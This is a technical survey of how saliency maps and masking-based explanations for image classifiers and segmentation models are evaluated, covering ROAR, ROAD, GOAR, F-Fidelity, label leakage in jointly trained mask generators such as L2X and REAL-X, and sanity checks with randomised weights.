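| Fill | What survives of the hidden area | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Only its outline | Looks like a real object or a pattern |
| Blur | Average brightness and large shapes | The model still recognises the object |
| Noise instead of the pixels | Only its outline | Unfamiliar texture |
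| Noise on top of the pixels, as in U-Noise's training | Average brightness of areas | Unfamiliar texture, with large shapes still visible |
| Estimate from neighbouring pixels | Whatever the neighbours imply | Restores scattered pixels, smooths over large areas |
| Content generated by a second network | Whatever that network infers | Invented details |

### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

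ROAR ("remove and retrain") deals with distribution shift by training a new model on images whose pixels have already been replaced. Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels of every training and test image with the map being evaluated, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the result. The more its accuracy falls, the better the map's score. They did this for 18 kinds of map on three image collections, then repeated everything, keeping the top pixels instead of removing them. This produced 540 altered datasets with five training runs each, or 2,700 runs.

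Several popular methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels on every dataset, whatever share of the pixels was hidden. These were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of backpropagation that discards negative signals). They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the model. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, didn't help, but squaring those maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, helped a lot. Without retraining, the basic gradient maps had seemed reasonably good, because removing the pixels they marked made accuracy fall fast.

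The retrained network is not the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they say, the pixels were either useless or redundant.

ROAR can rate an input as unimportant even when the original model depends on it. Suppose a model receives three measurements, $u + 2z$, $u + z$ and $u$, where $u$ is a large random disturbance and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The model subtracts the third from the first, gets $2z$ and is always right. The third measurement alone contains no information about the label, but setting it to zero leaves the model with $u + 2z$, which is mostly disturbance. A model retrained without the third measurement can subtract the second from the first and still always be right, so ROAR would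 rate the third as unimportant.

In the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR, four of the 16 features carry information about the label, but all 16 share one large disturbance. They tested a ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first, which they called the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They took this as support for retraining. But a least-squares model fitted to such data gives weight to the 12 features to cancel the disturbance, so the fall without retraining largely reflected the model's actual use of those features.

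ROAR therefore measures whether a map finds pixels whose information is hard to replace, given the dataset and the architecture. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more an indicator of key features in the dataset than a measure of one particular model. That can be useful, but a hospital checking the segmentation model it already uses needs to know whether a map explains that particular model.

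Hooker and colleagues' reversed version keeps the highest-ranked pixels and hides the rest, which makes it closer to a retention curve, but it hardly distinguished between methods. Their explanation is that it is easier to choose pixels to keep than to choose the pixels whose removal does the most damage.

### ROAD: separating the pixels from the mask

Retraining also allows leakage, where the shape of the mask gives the classifier information about the right answer. For example, if the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture, and a good map marks the object, hiding the marked pixels in grey leaves a grey shape on that side. A retrained classifier can get the answer from the position of the shape, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

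Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate this effect from the one the test should measure. They use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits that one variable gives about another. It stands in for accuracy, because more information about the class usually allows higher accuracy. For a filled image $x'$, a class $C$ and a mask $M$,

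$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{score}} = \underbrace{I(x';C \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(M;C \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

Feature information, which the test should measure, is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask. Mask information is what the mask's shape reveals on its own. The mitigator is what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image. A constant fill reveals exactly where the mask lies, so the mask adds nothing to the filled image. The mitigator is therefore zero, and the mask information counts in full.

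In the left-or-right example, if both sides are equally common and the object is completely hidden, feature information is 0 bits and mask information is 1 bit. With a grey fill, the score is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill left no trace of the mask, the mitigator would be 1 bit and the score would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Leakage of this size occurs in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using only the black-and-white masks. With masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a classifier given the full images. They also trained a small network to identify filled pixels, and it made almost no mistakes with a constant fill.

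#### Filling from the neighbours

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses a fill that is harder to spot. It replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones.

Suppose one pixel is missing. Its side neighbours have the values 0.30, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.48, and its diagonal neighbours have 0.24, 0.36, 0.48 and 0.60. The estimate is

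$$\frac{1.56}{6} + \frac{1.68}{12} = 0.26 + 0.14 = 0.40$$

ROAD then adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1) so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact fit to the formula.

When hidden pixels touch, their estimates depend on each other. If the side neighbour with the value 0.48 is missing too, the estimate for the first pixel becomes $p = 0.32 + q/6$, where $q$ is the estimate for that neighbour. If the known pixels around the neighbour contribute 0.38, then $q = 0.38 + p/6$. Solving the two equations gives $p \approx 0.39$ and $q \approx 0.45$. A large hidden area produces thousands of linked equations, but each involves at most nine pixels, so a computer can solve them quickly.

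The choice of fill changes the curves greatly. The next table gives Rong and colleagues' results for one kind of map, Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad. The original classifier correctly classified 84.5% of the untouched images.

| Pixels hidden | Constant, original model | Constant, retrained | Neighbours, original model | Neighbours, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important 10% | 74.3% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
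| Least important 50% | 57.6% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| Least important 90% | 46.7% | 76.9% | 56.7% | 72.8% |
| Most important 10% | 44.1% | 74.9% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| Most important 50% | 14.7% | 75.0% | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| Most important 90% | 10.9% | 65.2% | 24.6% | 60.4% |

With the same map and hiding order, the original model lost 27 points when the least important half of the pixels was replaced with a constant fill, and under 4 points with the neighbour fill. Anyone reporting how much of an image can be hidden has to report the fill too, because changing the fill alone could make a disappointing result look impressive.

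The rows for the most important pixels show the leakage. With a constant fill and retraining, accuracy was the same with 50% of the pixels hidden as with 10%. It would probably have fallen if the classifier depended on the remaining pixels, so the classifier was presumably using the mask's shape to compensate for the hidden ones.

#### Did the rankings become more consistent?

Rong and colleagues ranked eight kinds of map, four based on Integrated Gradients and four on Guided Backprop. They measured how well the rankings from different tests agreed, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also tried GAIN, a generative adversarial network that learns to fill in missing pixels.

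| Rankings compared, CIFAR-10 | Constant | Neighbours | GAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Most against least important first, original model | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Retrained against original model, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against original model, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With a constant fill and retraining, Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad was the worst of its family of four methods when the most important pixels were hidden first, and the best when the least important were hidden first. Leakage would have this effect because it keeps accuracy high in both tests, which is a bad result in the first test and a good one in the second. With the neighbour fill, Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad was the best in both tests. The variance-based version, one of the two that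 did so well in ROAR's original experiments, came last.

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining from ROAD because the rankings from retrained and original models agreed closely. Testing one kind of map took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. Only the rankings agree, though, and the models' accuracies can still be far apart. When the neighbour fill hid the most important half of the pixels, retraining raised accuracy from 45.6% to 67.5%, so unfamiliar images were still reducing the original model's accuracy.

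The gain in consistency did not fully carry over to Food-101, a dataset of larger food photographs. Agreement between the two orders rose from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining, but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, which ROAD omits. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves were often very close, so small differences could change their ranking. Retrained and original models still agreed at 0.81 in both orders, which supports skipping retraining to save time but does not show that the two orders give consistent results.

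GAIN's fill was the hardest of the three to detect, so it should have leaked least, but the two orders agreed with each other less under GAIN than under the simple neighbour fill. Reduced leakage therefore can't fully explain the neighbour fill's consistency. GAIN also added patterns to a dog's coat that were not in the original, and produced visible artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. Disagreement between the orders may not be an error, since one tests necessity and the other sufficiency.

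The shape of the hidden area matters more for learned masks than these experiments can show. Gradient maps mark scattered pixels, so most hidden pixels have visible neighbours. Since neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, the neighbour fill partly restores what the test is meant to hide. A noise mask for the pancreas tends to hide large connected areas, which the fill replaces with values that vary smoothly between the edges. If only the pancreas stays visible, the fill spreads the brightness at its border outwards and erases the outline the segmentation model has to find. Dice could then fall even though the whole organ is still visible.

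### Smooth maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that the neighbour fill doesn't remove. They blurred saliency maps with a Gaussian filter before testing them. The filter doesn't depend on the model or the image, so blurring can't add information about what the model uses. Yet in a 2026 version of the paper, blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

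A less informative map can get a better score. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the label always equals the first. One explainer correctly marks the pixel each model treats as important, which is the first for some models and the second for others. Removing the marked pixel then loses the information that determines the label only when that pixel is the first. If an explainer always marks the first pixel, that information is lost every time. This explainer scores better, even though its map is the same for every model and so gives no information about any of them.

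With real photographs, blurring helps because it makes the hidden pixels clump together. Song and colleagues retrained on CUB-200 bird photographs with either random scattered pixels or a single random rectangle hidden. With half the image hidden, accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% hidden, it was 62% and 5%. Neither mask was based on the model, but the rectangle would count as an excellent explanation under ROAR. Across ordinary saliency maps, the smoothness of the mask accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

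The detailed maps in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and the masks of Fong and colleagues. Smoothing them closed the gap, which suggests that ROAR favors smoother maps. A retention test should instead favor scattered masks, because they leave visible pixels all over the parts they hide. A comparison between a blocky Grad-CAM map and a finely detailed noise mask therefore partly reflects their shapes.

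### Subtracting the map from the image

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to erasing pixels because erasure is all or nothing, so it can miss differences in how much importance a map gives each pixel. In one example, the two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One map gives the pixels scores of 1, 2 and 0, and another gives them 2, 1 and 0. A retrained model fails only when both useful pixels are gone, so the maps tie, even though the first better matches the real differences between the classes.

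GOAR subtracts the map from the image, more strongly at each stage. Subtraction alone would leave a trace of the map that a retrained model could learn to use, and with subtraction alone every method did worse than a random one. So GOAR adds a little noise and then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to turn the image back into something like a natural picture. It then retrains the classifier and counts every image that has been misclassified at any stage so far.

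Park and colleagues ran a test with 64 numbers per example, where the correct map was known, and mixed increasing amounts of noise into that map. GOAR's scores got worse as the map did, while ROAR and ROAD gave all versions the same score. GOAR also matched known answers better than ROAR on three tabular datasets. It separated the methods more clearly on photographs too, but there were no known answers to show whether it ranked them correctly.

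Subtraction makes sense for a gradient, which has a sign and points in a direction that changes the output. A Grad-CAM map or a noise mask shows only how important each area is, so subtracting it would just darken the marked area. Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank them, as these maps do. GOAR also needs a diffusion model for the type of image being tested, and it still evaluates a retrained classifier.

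### Preparing the model for missing pixels

Another remedy is to train a model on images with random masks, which don't depend on the class or on any particular map. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches of each image blacked out at random. The retrained model's predictions changed far less often when patches were removed, and the hiding test now distinguished the model's LIME map from a random one.

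*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the finished classifier, training it a little further on images with random parts missing. The same fine-tuned model is used to test every map. The test removes a random selection of the pixels a map marks, but never more than a share $\beta$ of the whole image, the same share that was missing in fine-tuning. Suppose a map marks 4,000 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and the tester wants to remove half of the marked ones. With $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 1,000 pixels, so the test removes a random quarter of the marked pixels instead.

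To check the method, Zheng and colleagues replaced reasonable maps step by step with noise, which gave them versions in a known order from best to worst. For Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, removing important pixels with ROAR ranked the versions almost backwards, with a correlation of 0.99 where −1 would be perfect. Plain removal without retraining scored 0.81 and F-Fidelity scored −0.60. On Tiny-ImageNet, ROAR scored 0.63, plain removal −0.97 and F-Fidelity −1.00. ROAR ranked noisier maps higher, which is the reverse of what Song and colleagues found, so the direction of its bias may depend on the data.

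Removing the unimportant pixels was far more reliable. When Zheng and colleagues compared areas under the curve, every method recovered the correct order in both collections, including plain removal with no retraining or fine-tuning. This supports using retention curves, although telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than telling two good methods apart.

F-Fidelity has two limitations. The fine-tuned model is similar but not identical to the explained model, and it may have learned to use evidence the original ignores. Also, because the test never hides more than a fraction $\beta$ of the image, it can't show that a model works with, say, 60% hidden unless fine-tuning hid that much.

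Vision transformers don't need a fill, because they can run with the hidden patches left out. They turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, which also records the patch's position, so the remaining tokens still make sense when others are deleted. When Jain and colleagues deleted tokens, the transformer kept most of its answers with large parts of the image gone, and its wrong answers stayed related to the picture. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar cases, where a transformer classified pictures correctly without the hidden tokens and ResNet-50 misread the masked versions. The method works only for whole patches and only if the explained model is a transformer, so it doesn't help with a convolutional U-Net. The positions of the remaining tokens also still reveal the mask's shape.

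### Choosing a fill

Anyone still training a model should consider hiding random areas in some of its training images. The model will then have learned to handle missing pixels, so they can test it directly on images with hidden areas. If the model is a transformer, they can delete the tokens for those areas instead.

To rank several maps for a trained convolutional classifier, the neighbour fill without retraining is a sensible first choice because it takes little compute and needs no second model. It can restore scattered pixels, so a second test with a constant fill is worth running. Winning under both fills is much stronger evidence for a map than winning under only one. For a segmentation model, noise with the image's own mean and standard deviation is a better second fill if the neighbour fill blurs away outlines.

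Two quick checks show whether the result depends on the fill. One is to cover an area that shouldn't matter, such as a part of the liver far from the pancreas, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the model is probably reacting to the fill, or it uses that area after all, and trying another fill there will usually show which. The other is to blur every map slightly and score it again. If blurring changes a score by more than the difference between two methods' scores, that difference is too small to support a claim about which method explains the model better.

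If a model collapses under every fill, the next step is to fine-tune it on randomly masked images. Full retraining is best kept for questions about the data, such as whether scans contain enough information outside the pancreas to locate it. A constant fill is a poor choice for retraining, because the new model can learn to predict from the shape of the hole.

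## When the mask itself gives away the answer

Leakage is an even greater risk when a mask generator and a classifier train together, because training then rewards any signal that passes between them. The generator sees the whole image, so it can identify the class and encode it in which pixels it shows.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated this with two well-known methods, L2X and INVASE. Each consists of a selector, which is a mask generator that either shows or hides each pixel, and a predictor, which classifies what is left. In its general form, training adjusts both networks to maximise

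$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid \text{masked image}) - \lambda \times \text{number of visible pixels}\big]$$

where $q$ is the probability the predictor gives the right label $y$. (L2X fixes the number of pixels in advance instead of penalising it.)

### A code made of pixel positions

Suppose the images are handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The selector could show only the first pixel for every "0", only the second for every "1", and so on. The predictor could then identify the digit from the position of the visible pixel alone, even if that pixel were black in every image.

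Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours such codes. The best solution shows at most one pixel if the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the objective penalises each visible pixel. Masks can also encode uncertain labels. With up to two visible pixels, there are 1 + 784 + 306,936 = 307,721 possible masks, and each can stand for a different set of ten probabilities.

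They tested this on MNIST, choosing for each method the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% scored by a classifier given the full images. They then scored the same masks with EVAL-X, a separate classifier that had not been trained on any of the selectors' masks.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
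| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with one visible pixel per image. Under EVAL-X, its accuracy was about the same as always answering "1", the most common digit. The rule for choosing settings favours compact explanations because people want them, but this also favours encoding, since a code needs fewer pixels than real evidence does.

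Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor only on random masks, so the predictor can't learn a code from the selector. The control, BASE-X, uses the same optimiser but trains the predictor and selector together. It showed few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7. The difference between 56.9% and 86.7% therefore comes from training the predictor separately, not from a better optimiser. REAL-X still loses seven points under EVAL-X, perhaps because its selector exploits quirks of the one predictor it trains against.

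The second experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The selectors chose blocks of pixels instead of single pixels. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, where INVASE and BASE-X fell to 52.3% and 51.7%. With only 300 test images, guessing would usually score between about 44% and 56%, so none of these three methods clearly beat guessing, while REAL-X did better.

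Two radiologists also reviewed the selections for 50 of the X-rays and ranked the methods by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The ranking measures plausibility, and it favors methods that show more of the heart. But it supports the EVAL-X result, because it suggests that the other methods' predictors were getting their answers from something a radiologist couldn't see in the visible blocks.

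### Why the evaluator needs random masks

Retraining a classifier on L2X's own masks would not reveal that the position of the visible pixel encodes the class. The same pixel would be visible in every training image of a "3", so the new classifier would learn which position stands for which digit, just as the original predictor did. ROAR has this weakness because it retrains on the masks it evaluates.

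EVAL-X trains a classifier on images whose pixels are each shown or hidden by a coin flip. Because the mask doesn't depend on the image, the positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the digit, and the classifier can learn only from their values. With unlimited data and perfect training, it would return the true probability of each label given any set of visible pixels.

In practice, masks drawn by coin flips vary little in how many pixels they show. Out of 784 pixels, they show 392 on average with a standard deviation of 14, so a mask with one visible pixel almost never occurs in training, and EVAL-X has to extrapolate to score L2X's masks. The extrapolation hardly matters on MNIST, since no single pixel can identify a digit, but it could distort the score of a mask that shows 5% of a CT slice. It would be better to first choose the share of pixels to hide at random, and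 then hide patches as well as single pixels.

Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on artificial data with only 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X's scores were 0.001 to 0.027 lower than those of the separate models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only L2X and INVASE changed order, on one dataset where their EVAL-X scores differed by 0.002. But with so few features, coin flips regularly produce small subsets, so this check doesn't cover the problem with large images.

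### Features that decide which others matter

Jointly trained masks have a second fault, which is harder to notice because the visible pixels do contain evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If the patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to their risk, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

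A selector can read the troponin value, use it to choose which scan to show, and leave troponin hidden. The predictor loses nothing, because the choice of scan already indicates whether troponin was abnormal. Showing troponin as well would only raise the penalty for revealing inputs. A doctor who reads the explanation would conclude that the model ignores troponin, although every prediction depends on it. Such inputs are called control flow features.

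On three artificial datasets, one feature decided which of the other features determined the label. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24 to 62% of cases.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding in a way that covers both faults. An explanation encodes if, given the values in the selected region, also knowing that the method selected that region changes the probability of the label.

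Their main example has three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each set by a fair coin. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ 90% of the time. If $c = 0$, it equals $b$ 90% of the time. A mask shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, and never shows $c$. For someone who sees the value of $a$ and knows nothing about how the mask chose it, the label matches with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

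Someone who knows the rule can infer that $c = 1$, which raises the probability to 0.9. The 0.2 increase comes entirely from the choice of bit.

ROAR gives this mask its best possible score, because the other two bits carry no information about the label without the selected one. Accuracy under EVAL-X doesn't reveal the problem either. An evaluator that sees $a$ predicts that the label equals $a$ and is right 90% of the time, as often as it would be with all three bits. The only sign of encoding is that the evaluator assigns these predictions a probability of 0.7 rather than 0.9.

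EVAL-X can also score explanations by the average log-probability of the right label. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the very best score of this kind never encodes. That guarantee is weak, because an encoding explanation can still beat an honest one that isn't the best. Here are the scores for the three-bit example:

| Mask shows | Encodes? | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
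| $c$, and whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | No | −0.33 |
| Whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 |

If only one bit may be visible, the first mask is ruled out and the encoding mask scores best. REAL-X failed in this way in an experiment by Puli and colleagues with pictures made of four patches. A colour on the left determined which of two animal photographs on the right set the label, "cat" or "dog". When REAL-X could show only one patch, it always showed the photograph that the colour selected and never the colour. Training the predictor on random masks therefore does not prevent encoding when the size limit is too small to show all the evidence.

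Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X for how much the choice of region reveals about the label beyond the values in that region. On the animal pictures, EVAL-X scored the encoding mask at −0.41 and a mask that always showed the same patch at −0.61. STRIPE-X scored them at −0.87 and −0.61, correctly ranking the encoding mask lower. However, STRIPE-X needs another classifier to estimate how predictable the mask's choice is, and any error in that estimate is multiplied by 20 at the weight they used.

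### Can a mask avoid leakage altogether?

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) derive the exact condition under which a mask leaks nothing. The probability of choosing a region may depend only on the values inside that region, not on anything hidden or the label.

They illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with two random bits whose sum is the label. The mask follows this rule:

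| Bits | Mask shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First bit, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second bit, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second bit, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each case looks different, so a predictor can recover both bits and the label even though the mask hides 62.5% of the values. In a larger test with ten binary features, Oosterhuis and colleagues computed the best accuracy a mask could reach without leakage for each number of visible features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded that limit, so all four methods leak. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with two visible features, which is impossible from their values alone.

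An alternative method, SUWR, starts with everything hidden and reveals the image step by step. It bases each choice only on what it has already revealed, and it never hides anything again. It therefore makes its first choice before seeing any of the image, using the same probabilities for every image. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, SUWR was more accurate with six patches of 3 by 3 pixels than a method that revealed the same ten patches for every image. But SUWR trains its own predictor, so it can't explain an existing model.

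The condition is too strict for most saliency maps. Any generator that takes the whole image as input can violate it, even one that only marks a seal's face, because adding a second, clearer seal to the hidden area might move the mask. A violation shows that the mask contains information about hidden pixels. It doesn't show whether the explained model uses that information, which is what matters when the model is frozen.

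A fill that leaves no visible hole also prevents leakage. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) achieves this with planted triggers, small patterns that make a model give a chosen answer. The test replaces the pixels that a map marks with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the map has found the trigger, the result is the clean image, with no trace of the mask's shape. This only works for evidence that researchers planted, because the test needs a copy of the image without the evidence, and no such copy exists for a CT slice showing a patient's pancreas.

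### Maps computed for the right answer

Leakage can also occur without joint training. Grad-CAM and many other methods compute a map for one class, and researchers often choose the true class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". A map for "will be readmitted" ranks the word "denies" low because it counts against readmission. Hiding that word could raise the predicted probability of readmission from 55% to 80%. If the patient was in fact readmitted, the shortened note would seem more informative than the full one.

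In experiments on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes, seven methods computed maps for the true class. For many of them, the top-ranked part of the input predicted the label better on average than the whole input did. Estimation error could explain part of this gain, since an evaluator may handle small inputs better than large ones. Two other methods don't use the label, so they cannot leak it on average. Their gains over the whole input were smaller, so leakage probably explains most of the effect.

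Anyone who runs the hiding test should therefore compute Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class, and optimise the masks from Fong and colleagues' method for that class too. The maps and masks then can't leak the true label, although they can still make individual predictions look more certain than they are. A U-Noise generator learns from true labels but makes each new mask from the slice alone, so it has no access to a new patient's label.

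### SANM and U-Noise

SANM's mask generator and classifier train together, so the mask could come to encode the class. Its limits on mask size and smoothness rule out a code made of single pixels but still allow a coarser one. If a CIFAR-100 image is divided into 16 blocks and the mask shows five, there are 4,368 possible masks, more than enough to give each of the 100 classes its own.

Two parts of the method may limit encoding. The classifier must also work on unmasked images, which contain no code, so it has to learn ordinary visual features. The consistency loss trains it to respond more similarly to the masked and full images. However, a network can learn to use a code as well as visual features, and a code that conveyed the full image's embedding would also satisfy the consistency loss.

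Formby and colleagues report no test for whether the masks encode the answer. Their insertion and deletion tests use the jointly trained classifier, which would respond to such a code if there is one. Accuracy dropped on masked CIFAR-100 images, which is mild evidence against a complete code, since a complete code could have given the classifier everything it needed. Partial encoding remains possible. The lung scans don't provide the same evidence, because masking them caused no drop in accuracy.

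*U-Noise* freezes the model it explains, so the model can't learn to read a code in the masks, as happened with L2X. The generator could still find shapes that the frozen model already responds to, because its loss rewards any noise pattern that brings the output closer to the radiologist's outline. This possibility is an inference from how the method works, and the U-Noise paper doesn't examine it.

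U-Noise's maps assign the highest importance to the pancreas itself, which leaves a clean patch surrounded by noise. A segmentation model is trained to find an organ's boundary, and the edge of the clean patch is in roughly the right place, so the model might trace that edge. The paper's hiding test makes the edge even sharper by setting the surrounding pixels to zero.

Noise can also give away the answer without outlining the organ. Suppose the explained model needs the edge of the liver to tell the pancreas apart from a similar patch. If the generator covers that other patch, the model no longer has to distinguish the two, and noise over the liver doesn't hurt its prediction. The map would then mark the liver as unimportant even though the model relies on it in every slice without noise.

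The effect on the score could be large. In the earlier example, the radiologist outlined 80 pixels and the model 100, with 60 in common, which gave a Dice coefficient of 0.67. If noise covers 30 of the 40 wrongly labelled pixels and the model then treats them as background, it outlines only 70 pixels, and Dice rises to 120/150, or 0.80. The score rises because the generator has removed some of the explained model's mistakes, although the model itself is no better at finding the pancreas. A generator that starts out as a pancreas segmenter can remove these mistakes more easily.

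The published curve limits how strong this effect can be. Dice fell steadily once more than about 10% of the slice was hidden, so the shape of the visible area did not make up for the missing tissue. Weaker leakage could still have kept Dice higher than it would have been from the visible pixels alone.

### Three checks

The first check is an evaluator trained on random masks. If the goal is to explain the model and not the data, the evaluator should learn to reproduce the explained model's answers instead of the true labels. Puli and colleagues also make this distinction. For U-Noise, the random masks should include clean patches of many shapes and positions, so that the evaluator learns to ignore the edges of patches. If the explained model does much better than the evaluator on the same masked slices, the model is probably using the mask's shape. If it does worse, the result is harder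 to interpret, because unfamiliar noise can lower the model's score and cancel out the benefit of leakage. The three-bit example shows that the evaluator's probabilities need checking as well as its accuracy.

The second check is to give a classifier only the mask, as Rong and colleagues did to measure leakage in gradient maps. For segmentation, one can train a small network to predict the radiologist's outline from $B$ alone. A score no better than guessing rules out a simple position code. A high score shows only that leakage is possible, since a legitimate mask around a seal is often shaped like a seal. This check also misses control flow features. In the three-bit example, the mask reveals only $c$, which doesn't help predict the label by itself, so a classifier that sees only the mask would be right half the time.

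The third check applies one image's mask to a different image. With L2X, putting the mask for a "3" on a picture of a "7" should make the predictor answer "3" if it relies on the code in the mask. For U-Noise, the tester can apply the noise from a slice with a pancreas to a slice without one. If the model labels the clean patch "pancreas" only when the noise is added, the mask has produced the answer. Repeating this with clean patches of other shapes shows whether the model responds to a pancreas-like outline or to any area free of noise.

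This last check is the best one to run first because it needs no training and works on the frozen model. It can't detect noise that only removes the model's mistakes. To find that, the tester can count how many wrongly labelled pixels on the untouched slices disappear under the mask, and compare that count with the count for a mask of the same size from another patient.

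## Why looking at the map is not enough

Some methods produce convincing heatmaps even for networks with random weights, so people's tendency to trust a map that covers a tumour can mislead them. Their tendency to distrust a map made of specks in the background can also mislead them, because some scattered specks are enough for a network to produce its usual output.

### Maps of untrained networks

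*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps of several popular methods with the output of an edge detector. The edge detector uses no model, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Looking at a map therefore can't show whether it depends on the model.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputes the map at each stage. The other shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. If the map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it could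 not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

The results for random weights were:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | What random weights do to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with the pixel | Change it clearly |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last feature maps | Change it clearly |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient with negative signals discarded | Hardly change it |
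| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop multiplied by Grad-CAM | Hardly change it |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Gradient, or a sum of gradients, multiplied by the pixel's value | Scramble the signs but leave a similar picture |

Adebayo and colleagues count the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing, and Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM as failing. Integrated Gradients is harder to classify. In its map of a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once, a change that is not visible in a heatmap of absolute scores.

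The bird stays visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient is. Only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores, so the map shows the digit's shape even if the gradients are random.

Plain gradients can also trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues show why for a single-layer network that slides one filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient is then the sum of the filter weights applied to it at positions where the result was positive. In a flat area, the filter gives the same result at every position, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some results are set to zero, which removes their weights from the sum and changes the gradient.

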